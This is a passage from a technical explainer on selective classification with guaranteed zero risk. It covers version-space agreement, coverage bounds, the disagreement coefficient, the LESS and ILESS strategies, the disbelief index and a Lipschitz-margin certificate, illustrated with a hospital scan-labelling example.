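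### Two tests instead of an infinite list

The version space usually contains infinitely many hypotheses, so a program can't check them one by one. It doesn't need to. To decide about a test input x, it adds x to the training sample with the label "positive" and checks whether any hypothesis in the class fits the enlarged sample. It then does the same with the label "negative". If both enlarged samples have a hypothesis that fits, those two hypotheses are both in V and disagree about x, so the classifier must abstain. Conversely, if two hypotheses in V disagree about x, each fits one of the enlarged samples. If only one label can be fitted, it is the forced label, the one that every hypothesis in V gives to x. (The lemma as El-Yaniv and Wiener print it can be read as requiring an abstention when either sample has a fit, but their proof requires both.)

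For linear classifiers, a sample has a hypothesis that fits if it is linearly separable, meaning that a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent can divide the positive points from the negative ones. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, this is the same as asking whether there are weights w and a constant b with

yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

which is a standard problem in linear programming. For the four labelled points above, the two tests give these results:

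| Test point | Separable with label "positive" | Separable with label "negative" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | yes | no | positive |
| (5, 6) | yes | no | positive |
| (5, 2) | yes | yes | abstain |
| (0, 0.5) | yes | yes | abstain |
| (0, −3) | no | yes | negative |

The point (0, 3) can't be negative. Any separating line must put (0, −1) on the negative side, because it lies between the two negative points. If (0, 3) were negative too, the whole segment between them would be on the negative side. But that segment contains (0, 1), which must be on the positive side because it lies between the two positive points.

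The program does all this when a test input arrives and never constructs the agreement region, which can have a very complicated shape. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the method lazy for this reason and note that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner used a very similar test in 1994 to decide which labels to request. They cite a separability check whose worst-case running time grows as mr³, where m is the number of points and r is at most the smaller of m and the number of dimensions plus one.

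With more than two classes, the program tries each label in turn and answers if exactly one can be fitted. If none can, the version space is empty and the program should report an error. For a full neural network, each test would require a new training run, and failing to fit the enlarged sample wouldn't prove that no network of that kind could fit it.

### Rivest and Sloan's "I don't know"

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, described a learner with a guaranteed risk of zero, although El-Yaniv and Wiener wrote in 2010 that nobody had studied this kind of learning. The learner produces a program that outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and it is reliable if the program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". Since a program that always outputs "I don't know" would qualify, Rivest and Sloan also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with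 probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a share ε of inputs. Reliability must always hold, but usefulness may fail if the examples are unrepresentative. Similarly, El-Yaniv and Wiener's results guarantee zero risk with certainty, while their coverage guarantees hold with high probability.

Rivest and Sloan wanted a learner that could learn any concept computable by a reasonably small circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Under a common assumption in cryptography, no efficient learner can do this from labelled examples alone. They therefore add a teacher, who divides the concept into simple steps and teaches one per lesson. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rules on who counts as a dependant. One lesson covers "my child or my parent", another covers "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine these with conditions on income and support.

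Each step joins two conditions with AND or OR. There are few enough such formulas that the learner can list them all and keep every one that fits the examples. In each lesson the teacher gives the correct label only for the step being taught, so the learner has to rely on the formulas it kept for earlier steps. It discards any example on which the formulas for an earlier step disagree. On the remaining examples, the correct formula for each earlier step is among those that agree, so their common value must be right. If the learner had kept just one formula per step, an unnoticed mistake in an early lesson could mislead it in all the later ones.

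When the finished program receives a new case, it outputs "I don't know" if the formulas for any step disagree. Rivest and Sloan give the example of a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations in between have died, a case so rare that the training examples may not settle it. The program can also identify the step where the formulas disagree, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that step alone.

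### A larger hypothesis class answers fewer inputs

A learner that is unsure whether its hypothesis class contains the true classifier can use a larger class, but this may reduce coverage. If H₁ is a subset of H₂, every hypothesis in H₁ that fits the labels is also in the version space of H₂. So if two hypotheses in the smaller version space disagree about an input, both are also in the larger one, and the input is outside both agreement regions. Enlarging the class can therefore shrink the agreement region or leave it unchanged, but never extend it.

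This table uses the same four labels, at 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. Each class contains the one above it. Coverage again assumes evenly spread inputs.

| Hypothesis class | Where the rule abstains | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs at multiples of 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% |
| All cut-offs | 0.35 to 0.6 | 75% |
| Positive inside one interval | 0.35 to 0.6, and above 0.9 | 65% |
| Positive inside at most two intervals | everywhere except the four labelled inputs | 0% |

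With one interval, the positive range could end anywhere from 0.9 upwards, so the rule now abstains above 0.9. With two intervals, coverage drops to zero. A tiny second interval can make any unlabelled input outside 0.6–0.9 positive without affecting the four labels, and a gap between the two intervals can make any unlabelled input inside that range negative. ArtInt describes the extreme case, where the class contains every possible yes-or-no function and the version space implies nothing about any unseen example.

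The smaller class is safe only if it contains the true classifier. Suppose only the inputs from 0.5 to 0.95 are positive. No cut-off reproduces this, but several fit the four labels, and all of those label every input above 0.95 positive. The cut-off rule therefore mislabels these inputs, and its selective risk is 5/75, or 6.7%. The one-interval rule abstains on them and makes no mistakes. The four labels can't show which class to use, since both contain hypotheses that fit them.

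Even linear heads are too large a class for the hospital's 50 labelled scans. In 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can produce any labelling of up to 513 points, unless the points have a special alignment, such as three on one line. The labelled scans and one new scan make only 51 points, so for practically every unlabelled scan, linear heads can fit the 50 known labels with either label on the new scan. The rule therefore abstains on almost the entire archive. Answering more often requires a stronger assumption about the heads, such as a limit on how quickly their scores can change between embeddings.

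## How much agreement covers, with clean and with noisy labels

In a realizable problem, the consistent selective strategy never makes a mistake, but it is of little use if it abstains on nearly every input, as it does with linear heads on the hospital's archive. Its coverage depends on the hypothesis class, the number of labels and where the inputs lie. The coverage bounds below also assume that the labelled examples are a random sample from the distribution that produces later inputs.

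### A guarantee for finite classes

For a class H with a finite number |H| of hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that after m labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so coverage is at least about 92.8%. With 10,000 labels, it is at least about 99.3%.

The proof counts the ways in which coverage could turn out low:

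1. The version space V is one of the 2^|H| subsets of the class. Call a subset bad if its members agree on less than a share 1 − ε of all inputs.
2. All hypotheses in V give the training inputs their known labels. So V can only be a particular bad subset if all m training inputs fall where the members of that subset agree. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
3. The probability that V is any of the bad subsets is therefore at most 2^|H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

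In 1988, David Haussler published a better-known bound on the error rate of a single hypothesis that fits all the labels. The bound is (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses and comes to 0.76% with the same figures. The bound on abstention is almost ten times as large, and an example shows why a logarithm would not be enough for that bound.

Suppose there are 100 rare findings, each present in 0.1% of scans, and the other 90% of scans show none of them. Exactly one finding is malignant, but nobody knows which, so there are 100 hypotheses. A wrong hypothesis mislabels two findings, the one it marks as malignant and the one that really is, so its error rate is 0.2%. Among 1,000 labelled scans drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none shows the malignant finding. If none does, about 37 findings are missing from the sample, and any of them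 could be the malignant one. The rule has to abstain on every scan that shows one of these findings, which is 3.7% of scans. Each remaining hypothesis is nearly right, but they don't all err on the same scans, and the rule must abstain wherever any of them could be wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this kind to prove that their bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. For every class size and number of labels, and any δ up to 1/4, there are a class and a distribution for which, with probability at least δ,

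coverage ≤ 1 − (|H| − (16/3) ln(1/(1 − 2δ))) / 8m

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is 98.8%. So no general bound for classes of 100 hypotheses can guarantee a higher coverage than that with more than 95% confidence. Since no other rule with guaranteed zero risk can answer more inputs, the limit applies to all such rules.

Insisting on zero risk can therefore mean abstaining on many more inputs than a classifier that always answers would get wrong. In the example with 100 hypotheses, using any consistent hypothesis to answer every input gives an error rate of at most 0.76%, while ruling out errors may require abstaining on up to 7.2% of inputs. As a compromise, the classifier can answer each input in the disagreement region with a fixed probability α. Wrong answers then make up at most 0.76% · α of all inputs.

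If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs can replace |H| in the bound, because it also limits the number of different agreement regions. This is little help to the hospital, because for a pool of 10,000 scans the bound stays below zero until the hospital has labelled more than 6,900 scans drawn at random.

### Two arcs with no coverage at all

Most classes used in practice are infinite, and for these no guarantee can hold for every distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with straight lines in the plane and inputs spread evenly over two arcs that bulge towards each other, like ")(". The arcs belong to circles of radius √2 centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Points on the right arc are positive and points on the left arc are negative, so the vertical axis separates them.

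At any unlabelled point on the right arc, the tangent touches the arc only there and separates the rest of it from the left arc. Moving this line very slightly to the right cuts off a piece of the arc around the point, too small to contain a labelled example. The shifted line still fits all the labels, but it labels the point negative while the vertical axis labels it positive, so the rule must abstain. The same argument works on the left arc, so the agreement region contains no points of the arcs except the labelled ones. A finite number of points on a continuous arc has probability zero, so the coverage is zero however many labels there are.

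Yet any single line that fits the labels is likely to be accurate. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounded its error using the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in the plane and 513 for two-class linear heads on 512 numbers. For a VC dimension of 3, their classical bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every line that fits the labels of 1,000 random inputs mislabels at most 7.6% of inputs. As with the rare findings, every input is still mislabeled by at least one of the lines that fit, even though each line is nearly right.

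### Coverage from the few labels that matter

On easier distributions, a small part of the sample often determines the whole version space. The smallest such part is called the version space compression set, and its size is written n̂. In the earlier example of cut-offs with labels at 0.1, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9, the compression set is 0.35 and 0.6, so n̂ is 2. For cut-offs, n̂ never exceeds 2, however many labels there are. On the two arcs, removing any labelled point adds lines to the version space that cut that point off, so every label belongs to the compression set and n̂ = m.

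El-Yaniv and Wiener turn this into a coverage guarantee by treating the agreement region itself as a classifier, with the outputs "agreed" and "disputed". Its output on every training input is "agreed". It therefore fits a sample in which all labels are "agreed", and the standard bound for classifiers that fit their sample limits how often a new input will be "disputed". The result is

coverage ≥ 1 − (2/m) · [γ ln(2em/γ) + ln(2/(aδ))]

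with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ is the VC dimension of the family of agreement regions that n̂ labelled examples can produce, and a is the share of the permitted failure probability that one assigned in advance to compression sets of size n̂. For cut-offs, the disputed inputs always form one interval, so γ is 2. The learner can count n̂ after seeing the labels, which makes this guarantee useful even when nothing is known about the distribution.

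For linear classifiers, n̂ is small if the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, which are bell-shaped in every direction. A positive example can belong to the compression set only if it is a corner of the convex hull of the positive examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and the same holds for negative examples. On the arcs, every example is a corner. In a Gaussian cloud, most examples lie in the interior, and the expected number of corners grows only as (log m)^(d−1) in d dimensions. El-Yaniv and Wiener conclude that the share of inputs on which the rule abstains is at most of the order of

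(log m)^(d²) / m

multiplied by a factor that depends on d and δ. For any fixed d, this goes to zero as m grows, but it may take a very long time to do so. If one ignores the factor and uses natural logarithms, the expression drops below 1 at about 5,500 labels in two dimensions and at about 25 trillion in three. In the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 embedding, the guarantee has no practical value. The true abstention rate may be much lower than this bound.

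*Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) cites a more favourable case, in which the d measurements vary independently and continuously, and the positive inputs fill a box that contains at least a fraction λ of all inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the compression set then has at most (8d/λ) ln(8d/δ) members, however large the sample is.

### The disagreement coefficient

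The statistician Steve Hanneke measures the same difficulty in another way. Let f* be the true classifier, and consider all hypotheses that differ from f* on at most a share r of inputs. This set is called a ball of radius r around f*, written B(f*, r). Let ΔB(f*, r) be the probability of its disagreement region, meaning the inputs on which some two members of the ball disagree. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of this probability to the radius:

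θ(r₀) = sup ΔB(f*, r) / r, over all r > r₀

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true cut-off is 0.5. The cut-offs that differ from it on at most 1% of inputs are those from 0.49 to 0.51. They disagree with one another only on inputs between 0.49 and 0.51, which make up 2% of the total. This is twice the 1% radius, and the ratio is the same for every small radius, so the coefficient is 2.

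In the example of rare findings, every wrong hypothesis differs from the true one on at most 0.2% of scans, but together they disagree on 10% of scans, so the ratio is 50. On the two arcs, even a ball of tiny radius r contains, for any given point, a line that cuts off a piece around it. The ball's disagreement region therefore has probability 1, and the ratio 1/r grows without limit as r shrinks.

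The coefficient converts a bound on error into a bound on abstention. If every hypothesis in the version space has an error rate of at most r, the version space lies inside B(f*, r), and the rule abstains on at most θ · r of the inputs. So if 1,000 labels guarantee that all consistent cut-offs have an error rate of at most 1%, the rule abstains on at most 2 · 1% = 2% of inputs. On the arcs, the bound is (1/r) · r = 1, which allows the rule to abstain on every input.

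Wiener and El-Yaniv list other known values. For cut-offs, the coefficient is at most 2 under any distribution. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it grows only as √d. This doesn't conflict with the result for the arcs, because a boundary through the origin can't cut off a small piece at an arbitrary place.

In *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), Hanneke removes a factor of log m from the earlier bounds. If the compression set never has more than n members, the rule abstains, with probability at least 1 − δ, on at most a share

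(21n + 16 ln(3/δ)) / m

of inputs. The proof uses the fact that the disagreement region never grows. Suppose that after the first half of the labels, its probability is P. Only the labels in the second half that fall inside this region can shrink it further, and there are about Pm/2 of those. If there are N of them, the older bound shows that they reduce the region to a fraction of about (n/N) ln(N/n) of its former size. Because P is already of the order of n/m, N is a modest multiple of n, so the logarithm no longer depends on m.

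A version that holds for every distribution replaces n by the star number, the largest possible size of the compression set. The star number is the length of the longest list of points with the following property. For some hypothesis h₀, each point on the list has another hypothesis that differs from h₀ at that point and nowhere else on the list. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for lines in the plane.

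These bounds describe how abstention shrinks as m grows, but they are far from exact at ordinary sample sizes. For cut-offs on evenly spread inputs, direct calculation shows that after 1,000 labels the disputed interval contains at most 0.47% of inputs, with 95% confidence. Hanneke's bound gives 10.8%, and the older bound gives less than 6% despite its extra logarithm, because its constants are smaller.

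### When no hypothesis fits all the labels

All of this depends on the version space containing the best classifier, which noise can prevent. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), proposed a strategy that tolerates noise by keeping hypotheses that make a few more training errors than necessary. Wiener and El-Yaniv developed it further and named it LESS, for "low-error selective strategy". It has three steps:

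1. Find f̂, the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the m training examples.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose training error rate is at most s higher than that of f̂.
3. Answer f̂(x) wherever all the hypotheses kept give x the same label, and abstain elsewhere.

For a class of VC dimension d, the allowance is

s = 4 · √( 2 · (d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

This allowance is meant to keep the best hypothesis in the class, f*. Training error and true error are likely to differ by at most s/2, so the training error of f* is at most s/2 above its true error. Because f* is the best hypothesis, its true error is no higher than that of f̂. The true error of f̂ is in turn at most s/2 above the training error of f̂. Together, these bounds put the training error of f* at most s above that of f̂, so step 2 keeps f*. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2 over the random choice of the sample.

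LESS answers only where all the hypotheses it keeps agree, so its label there is the same as f*'s. Wiener and El-Yaniv call such a classifier pointwise-competitive. The 2011 paper required only that the classifier and f* have the same error rate on the answered inputs, although its proof already gave the stronger property.

The guarantee is now agreement with the best hypothesis in the class, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, lesions are malignant exactly when they are between 5 and 10 mm wide. If widths range evenly from 0 to 12 mm, the best cut-off is 5 mm, which mislabels the sixth of lesions wider than 10 mm. With enough labels, LESS keeps only cut-offs near 5 mm. All of these label an 11 mm lesion malignant, so LESS answers and is wrong every time. More labels wouldn't fix this, because they would only make the cut-offs cluster more tightly around 5 mm. The proof also requires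 that the training errors come from random sampling, so it doesn't cover labels chosen by an attacker.

The allowance s is large. For cut-offs, which have a VC dimension of 1, s is 66 percentage points with 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, so if f̂ has a training error of 5%, LESS keeps every cut-off with a training error of up to 71%. With 100,000 labels, s is still 7.6 points.

To bound how often LESS abstains, one needs to know that the hypotheses kept resemble f*. A low error rate alone doesn't ensure this, because two hypotheses can be equally accurate and make their mistakes in different places. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore assume what is known as a Bernstein condition. For classification errors, it requires constants β₁ ≥ 1 and 0 < β₂ ≤ 1 such that for every hypothesis f,

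P(f(X) ≠ f*(X)) ≤ β₁ · (error of f − error of f*)^β₂

The condition requires any hypothesis nearly as accurate as f* to give the same label as f* on nearly all inputs. If the true rule is a cut-off and noise flips 5% of the labels at random, moving the cut-off by 0.1 raises the error rate by 0.09, so the condition holds with β₂ = 1 and β₁ = 1/0.9. When it holds, LESS abstains on at most β₁ · (2s)^β₂ · θ of the inputs, with high probability. Since s shrinks roughly as 1/√m, halving this bound requires about four times as many labels even when β₂ = 1. Without noise, the consistent selective strategy needs only about twice as many.

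### A smaller allowance and fewer assumptions

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv object that the Bernstein condition is hard to justify. It requires the best hypothesis to be essentially unique, which is unlikely with noisy data, and for an arbitrary class nobody knows whether it holds. Their improved strategy, ILESS, follows the same three steps as LESS but uses a different allowance. Their bound on its abstention rate does not require the Bernstein condition.

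The new allowance depends on how many training errors f̂ makes. When the true error rate is close to zero, training error is a much more precise estimate of it, just as a coin that almost never lands heads gives nearly the same count in every long series of throws. With A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ)), and R(f*) for the error rate of the best hypothesis, the allowance is at most

6A/m + 3 · √(A · R(f*) / m)

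If R(f*) is near zero, only the first term matters, and it shrinks roughly as 1/m, as in the noise-free case. If R(f*) is larger, the second term dominates and shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

The next table applies this to cut-offs on evenly spread inputs, with 100,000 labels and δ = 0.05. The figures are estimates that ignore the small random differences between training error and true error.

| Labels flipped by noise | LESS abstains on | ILESS abstains on |
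|---|---|---|
| none | 15% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 17% | 3% |

With 95% confidence, the consistent selective strategy would abstain on at most 0.005% of inputs if there were no noise. Even ILESS abstains far more than necessary if the labels are clean, because it has to allow for possible noise.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that with high probability, ILESS abstains on at most θ(R₀) · R₀ of the inputs, where

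R₀ = 2R(f*) + 11A/m + 6 · √(A · R(f*) / m)

The first term doesn't shrink with more labels, and a small example shows that something like it is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, every true label is negative, and the class contains two hypotheses. One labels the inputs below 0.05 positive, and the other labels those above 0.95 positive. Each has an error rate of 5%, so both are best. A pointwise-competitive classifier has to match both, because no finite sample can show whether they are exactly tied or one is slightly better. It must abstain on the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of inputs, a total of 10%, which is twice the error rate of the best hypothesis. In this example, abstaining happens to remove every error.

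When the best hypothesis stands out, the bound is much too pessimistic. For cut-offs with 5% of the labels flipped, the bound on ILESS's abstention rate is 29%, compared with the 3% in the table. The bound is most useful when R(f*) is small. If the disagreement coefficient also grows slowly as the radius shrinks, the abstention rate falls almost as 1/m until it reaches the order of R(f*). Gelbhart and El-Yaniv show that the converse also holds, and that both properties are equivalent to a form of active learning needing far fewer labels.

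### Forcing the opposite label

As with clean labels, two fits are enough to decide about an input x, as El-Yaniv and Wiener show. The first finds f̂, as in step 1 of LESS. The second finds f̃, the hypothesis with the fewest training errors among those that give x the opposite label from f̂. The difference between their training error rates is the disbelief index:

D(x) = training error of f̃ − training error of f̂

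LESS abstains on x exactly when D(x) ≤ s. If D(x) is at most s, step 2 keeps both f̂ and f̃, which disagree about x. If D(x) is greater than s, step 2 drops f̃ and every other hypothesis that disagrees with f̂ about x, since each has at least as many training errors as f̃. With clean labels and s = 0, LESS is the consistent selective strategy.

As an example with cut-offs, suppose ten labelled inputs lie at 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. Those at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are negative and the others are positive. The best cut-offs lie between 0.5 and 0.6 and make one error, at 0.2. The table shows the fewest errors a cut-off can make if it must give a new input the opposite label from the best cut-offs.

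| New input | Label from the best cut-off 0.58 | Fewest errors with the opposite label | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | negative | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | positive | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | positive | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | positive | 5 | 0.4 |

Forcing a negative label on 0.95 moves the cut-off above four correctly labelled positive examples, which are then misclassified. A cut-off of 0.52 gives 0.55 a positive label without adding errors on the ten labelled examples.

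The index therefore depends on how many more labelled examples a classifier must get wrong to give the input the opposite label, not on the input's distance from one boundary. An input far from the boundary can still have a low index if few labelled examples are near it. El-Yaniv and Wiener illustrate this with 150 points from two Gaussian clusters. The index is highest where the points are dense, while the distance score keeps rising towards the empty edges of the plane.

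One can also rank inputs by the index and abstain on the lowest first. This gives a full risk-coverage curve and avoids the large allowance s, but the guarantee of matching f* no longer applies.

### Experiments with support vector machines

Computing the index exactly is feasible for linear classifiers only when some classifier fits all the labels. With noise, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is a hard computational problem, and Wiener and El-Yaniv note that adding a constraint makes it impossible to approximate efficiently in the worst case. For their experiments they used support vector machines instead. These are classifiers that look for a boundary with a wide gap on both sides and pay a penalty for training examples on the wrong side. The approximation has four parts:

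- A very high penalty for errors (C = 100,000 in the usual notation) makes the machine care little about the gap and concentrate on reducing errors.
- To force a label on x, they add x to the training set with that label and give it ten times the weight of all the other examples together.
- The index varies a lot with the sample, so they compute it on 11 samples drawn with replacement from the training set and take the median.
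- Many inputs have the same index, since the training error can only change in steps of one example. Distance from the boundary breaks these ties.

El-Yaniv and Wiener tested this on six medical data sets from the UCI repository: Hypo, Pima, Hepatitis, Haberman, BUPA and Breast. Haberman, for example, records whether patients survived after breast cancer surgery. In each run, they randomly drew 100 training examples and 200 test examples (29 for the small Hepatitis set). They compared the index with the usual rule, which abstains on the inputs closest to the boundary, and averaged the risk-coverage curves over 500 runs.

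With linear classifiers, the disbelief index did significantly better than the distance rule on five of the six data sets, and there was no detectable difference on Hepatitis. The contrast was greatest on Pima, where the error rate with the distance rule never fell below 8% at any coverage, while the error rate with the index fell steadily to zero as coverage decreased. This would be expected if the classifier gets some of the inputs farthest from the boundary wrong, since with the distance rule it answers those at every coverage. On Haberman, the index reached error rates at coverages below 80% that the distance rule did not reach at any coverage.

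Wiener and El-Yaniv repeated the comparison with an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries, and found a significant advantage on all six data sets. On artificial data with a known best classifier, the two rules were indistinguishable at high coverage, and the index was better below 60% coverage. At low coverage, the index's error rate was well below the best classifier's error rate at full coverage.

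These results support using the index to rank inputs, but they don't test the guarantee of LESS. With 100 training examples, s is greater than 1 even for cut-offs on a single measurement, so LESS would keep every hypothesis and abstain on every input. The index was also compared only with distance from the boundary, and the classifiers were small by today's standards.

The index also takes much more computation than the distance rule. The distance rule needs one trained classifier for all the test inputs, while the index needs a separate constrained fit for each test input and each of the 11 samples, or 2,200 fits for 200 test inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv suggest computing the index once for a large set of unlabelled inputs and then training a second classifier to predict from an input alone whether to abstain.

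## A computable certificate from Lipschitz margins

The disbelief index needs a separate fit for each test input, and the agreement rule for linear heads abstains on almost all of the hospital's archive. Khosravani's preprint of May 2026 addresses both problems by limiting how steeply a head's scores can change from one embedding to another. If "benign" leads by a wide margin at a labelled scan, a head under this limit can't give a different label to a scan very close to that one. A program needs only the distances from the labelled scans to the rest of the pool to find where all such heads agree. With 50 labelled scans and a pool of 10,000, an ordinary laptop can compute the roughly 500,000 distances in seconds.

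### Margins and how fast they change

The network that produces the embeddings stays fixed, and only the head can vary. Write f_c(z) for the score that a head f gives class c at the embedding z. The margin of class c is its score minus the highest score of any other class:

M_c(z) = f_c(z) − max f_k(z), over all classes k ≠ c

If an image has scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and −0.5 for "truck", the margins are 0.8, −0.8 and −2.5. At most one class can have a positive margin, and if one does, it is the prediction.

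A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. For example, if such a function has L = 2 and a value of 5 at one point, its value at a distance of 1.5 must be between 2 and 8. Khosravani assumes that each class margin is Lipschitz, with a constant L_c that one can compute from the head. For a linear head, which gives class c the score w_c · z + b_c, one can use

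L_c = max ‖w_c − w_k‖, over all classes k ≠ c

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. To see why, note that the lead of c over one rival k changes by (w_c − w_k) · (z′ − z) when the embedding moves from z to z′. This is at most ‖w_c − w_k‖ times the distance moved. The margin is the smallest of these leads, and the smallest of several functions can't change faster than the steepest of them.

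Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the weights are (1, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "truck". The weights for "cat" and "dog" are 2 apart, and those for "truck" are √2 (about 1.41) from each of the others. So the constant is 2 for "cat" and "dog" and √2 for "truck". One can also use the largest constant, 2, for every class. An overestimate is safe because the constants only have to be upper bounds, but it reduces the number of points that get a label. For heads with several layers, Khosravani uses standard bounds computed from the weights of each layer.

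### Which heads stay in the version space

After obtaining labels for a set S of pool points, one trains a head on them and records a number mᵢ for each labelled point i that is at least zero and at most the head's margin for the correct class at that point. The head must first fit all the labels, because its margin at a misclassified point is negative, which leaves no valid choice of mᵢ.

The version space then contains every head that meets two conditions:

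- The margin of each class c is Lipschitz with constant L_c.
- At each labelled point i, the margin of the correct class is at least mᵢ.

Any head whose scores meet the two conditions is in the version space, even if it is nonlinear or training could not produce it. The trained head always meets them, so the version space is never empty.

The second condition requires more than fitting the labels. If every mᵢ were zero, a head that gave all classes the same score everywhere would qualify, and the heads would agree nowhere. With mᵢ set to the trained head's margins, the version space contains the heads whose margins at the labelled points are at least as large as the trained head's and whose slopes stay within the same limits. The certificate therefore depends on the trained head as well as the labels. Two heads that fit the same 50 labels can have different margins and slopes, and so can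 certify different parts of the pool.

### Bounds on the margin at an unlabelled point

Let d(u, i) be the distance between the embeddings of a pool point u and a labelled point i. If i is a cat, the margin of "cat" is at least mᵢ there and can fall by at most L_cat · d(u, i) on the way to u. Every labelled cat gives such a bound, and the highest one is the most informative. For any class c, this gives the lower envelope:

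LB_c(u) = max (mᵢ − L_c · d(u, i)), over labelled points i of class c

An upper bound on the margin of "cat" has to come from labelled points of other classes. At a labelled dog, the score for "dog" is at least mᵢ higher than the score for "cat". Since "dog" is one of the rivals of "cat", the margin of "cat" is at most −mᵢ there. It can rise by at most L_cat · d(u, i) on the way to u. The lowest of these bounds is the upper envelope:

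UB_c(u) = min (−mᵢ + L_c · d(u, i)), over labelled points i of other classes

If a class has no labelled points, its lower envelope is minus infinity. If all the labelled points belong to one class, its upper envelope is plus infinity.

At every pool point u, the margin of c under any head in the version space is between LB_c(u) and UB_c(u). If UB_c(u) is negative, no head in the version space can predict c at u, because the predicted class never has a negative margin. This is Khosravani's elimination rule. The classes that survive it form the feasible set

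Γ(u) = {c : UB_c(u) ≥ 0}

If only one class is left in this set, every head in the version space predicts it, and the classifier outputs that label.

For example, suppose L is 2 for every class, a labelled cat has m = 0.8, a labelled dog has m = 0.6, and their embeddings are 1 apart. The table shows the bounds for three unlabelled points on the line between the two embeddings.

| Distance from cat | Distance from dog | Margin of "cat" | Margin of "dog" | Output |
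|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.8 to −0.2 | cat |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.1 | abstain |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 to −0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | dog |

At the point 0.3 from the cat, the margin of "dog" is at most −0.8 + 2 · 0.3 = −0.2, which eliminates "dog". The same calculation eliminates "truck" and every other class except "cat". At 0.45 from the cat, the bound for "dog" is −0.8 + 2 · 0.45 = 0.1, so some head in the version space may still predict "dog". "Truck" has the same bound and is also feasible, although neither labelled image is a truck.

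### Two parameters that make the rules stricter

Khosravani gives two rules for outputting a label, with nonnegative parameters τ and κ. The singleton rule keeps a class as a candidate if its upper envelope is at least −τ, and outputs a label if exactly one candidate remains. With τ = 0, the candidates form the feasible set Γ(u). A larger τ eliminates fewer classes.

The gap rule can apply when several candidates remain. It outputs c if

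LB_c(u) ≥ κ, and LB_c(u) > UB_k(u) + τ for every other class k

Therefore, κ is the smallest guaranteed margin the rule accepts, and τ is the minimum amount by which that margin must exceed the largest margin any other class could have.

In the example, with τ = 0.3 and κ = 0, the singleton rule no longer labels the point at distance 0.3 from the cat, because the upper bound of −0.2 for "dog" is above −0.3. The gap rule still outputs "cat", since 0.2 is more than −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. If κ is 0.25, the guaranteed margin of 0.2 is too small and the classifier abstains. It also abstains if κ is 0 and τ is 0.5, because 0.2 is less than −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Khosravani proves that both rules are sound for every permitted τ and κ, meaning that whenever either one outputs a label, every head in the version space predicts that label.

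### The certified region is a union of balls

Khosravani's definitions imply that a positive lower envelope LB_c(u) forces the label c. If LB_c(u) is positive, the margin of c at u is positive under every head in the version space, so every head scores c higher than all other classes and predicts c. This contradicts the paper's statement that a positive lower envelope does not by itself force a label because the competing classes still have to be eliminated.

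This makes the certificate much simpler. The following argument is a deduction from the definitions and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that all classes share one constant L and that τ is zero.

1. LB_c(u) is positive exactly when mᵢ − L · d(u, i) is positive for some labelled point i of class c. In other words, u is less than mᵢ/L away from i, which puts it inside a ball of radius mᵢ/L around i.
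2. Inside that ball, the upper envelope of every other class is at most −mᵢ + L · d(u, i), which is negative. The singleton rule therefore eliminates all the other classes and outputs c.
3. Outside all the balls, −mᵢ + L · d(u, i) is at least zero for every labelled point. No upper envelope is negative, so every class is feasible. No lower envelope is positive, so the gap rule can't apply either.

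The certified region is therefore the union of the balls of radius mᵢ/L around the labelled points. In the example, the cat's ball has radius 0.4 and the dog's has radius 0.3, so the point 0.45 from the cat and 0.55 from the dog is outside both. With a shared L, the feasible set always contains either one class or all of them, so it never narrows ten classes down to two or three.

Balls around points with different labels can't overlap. If a point were inside both a cat's ball and a dog's ball, every head in the version space, including the trained one, would give it a positive margin for both classes, which is impossible. The radii of two balls with different labels therefore add up to at most the distance between their centres. If the hospital buys a benign and a malignant label for two scans whose embeddings are 0.02 apart, at least one of the balls has a radius of 0.01 or less.

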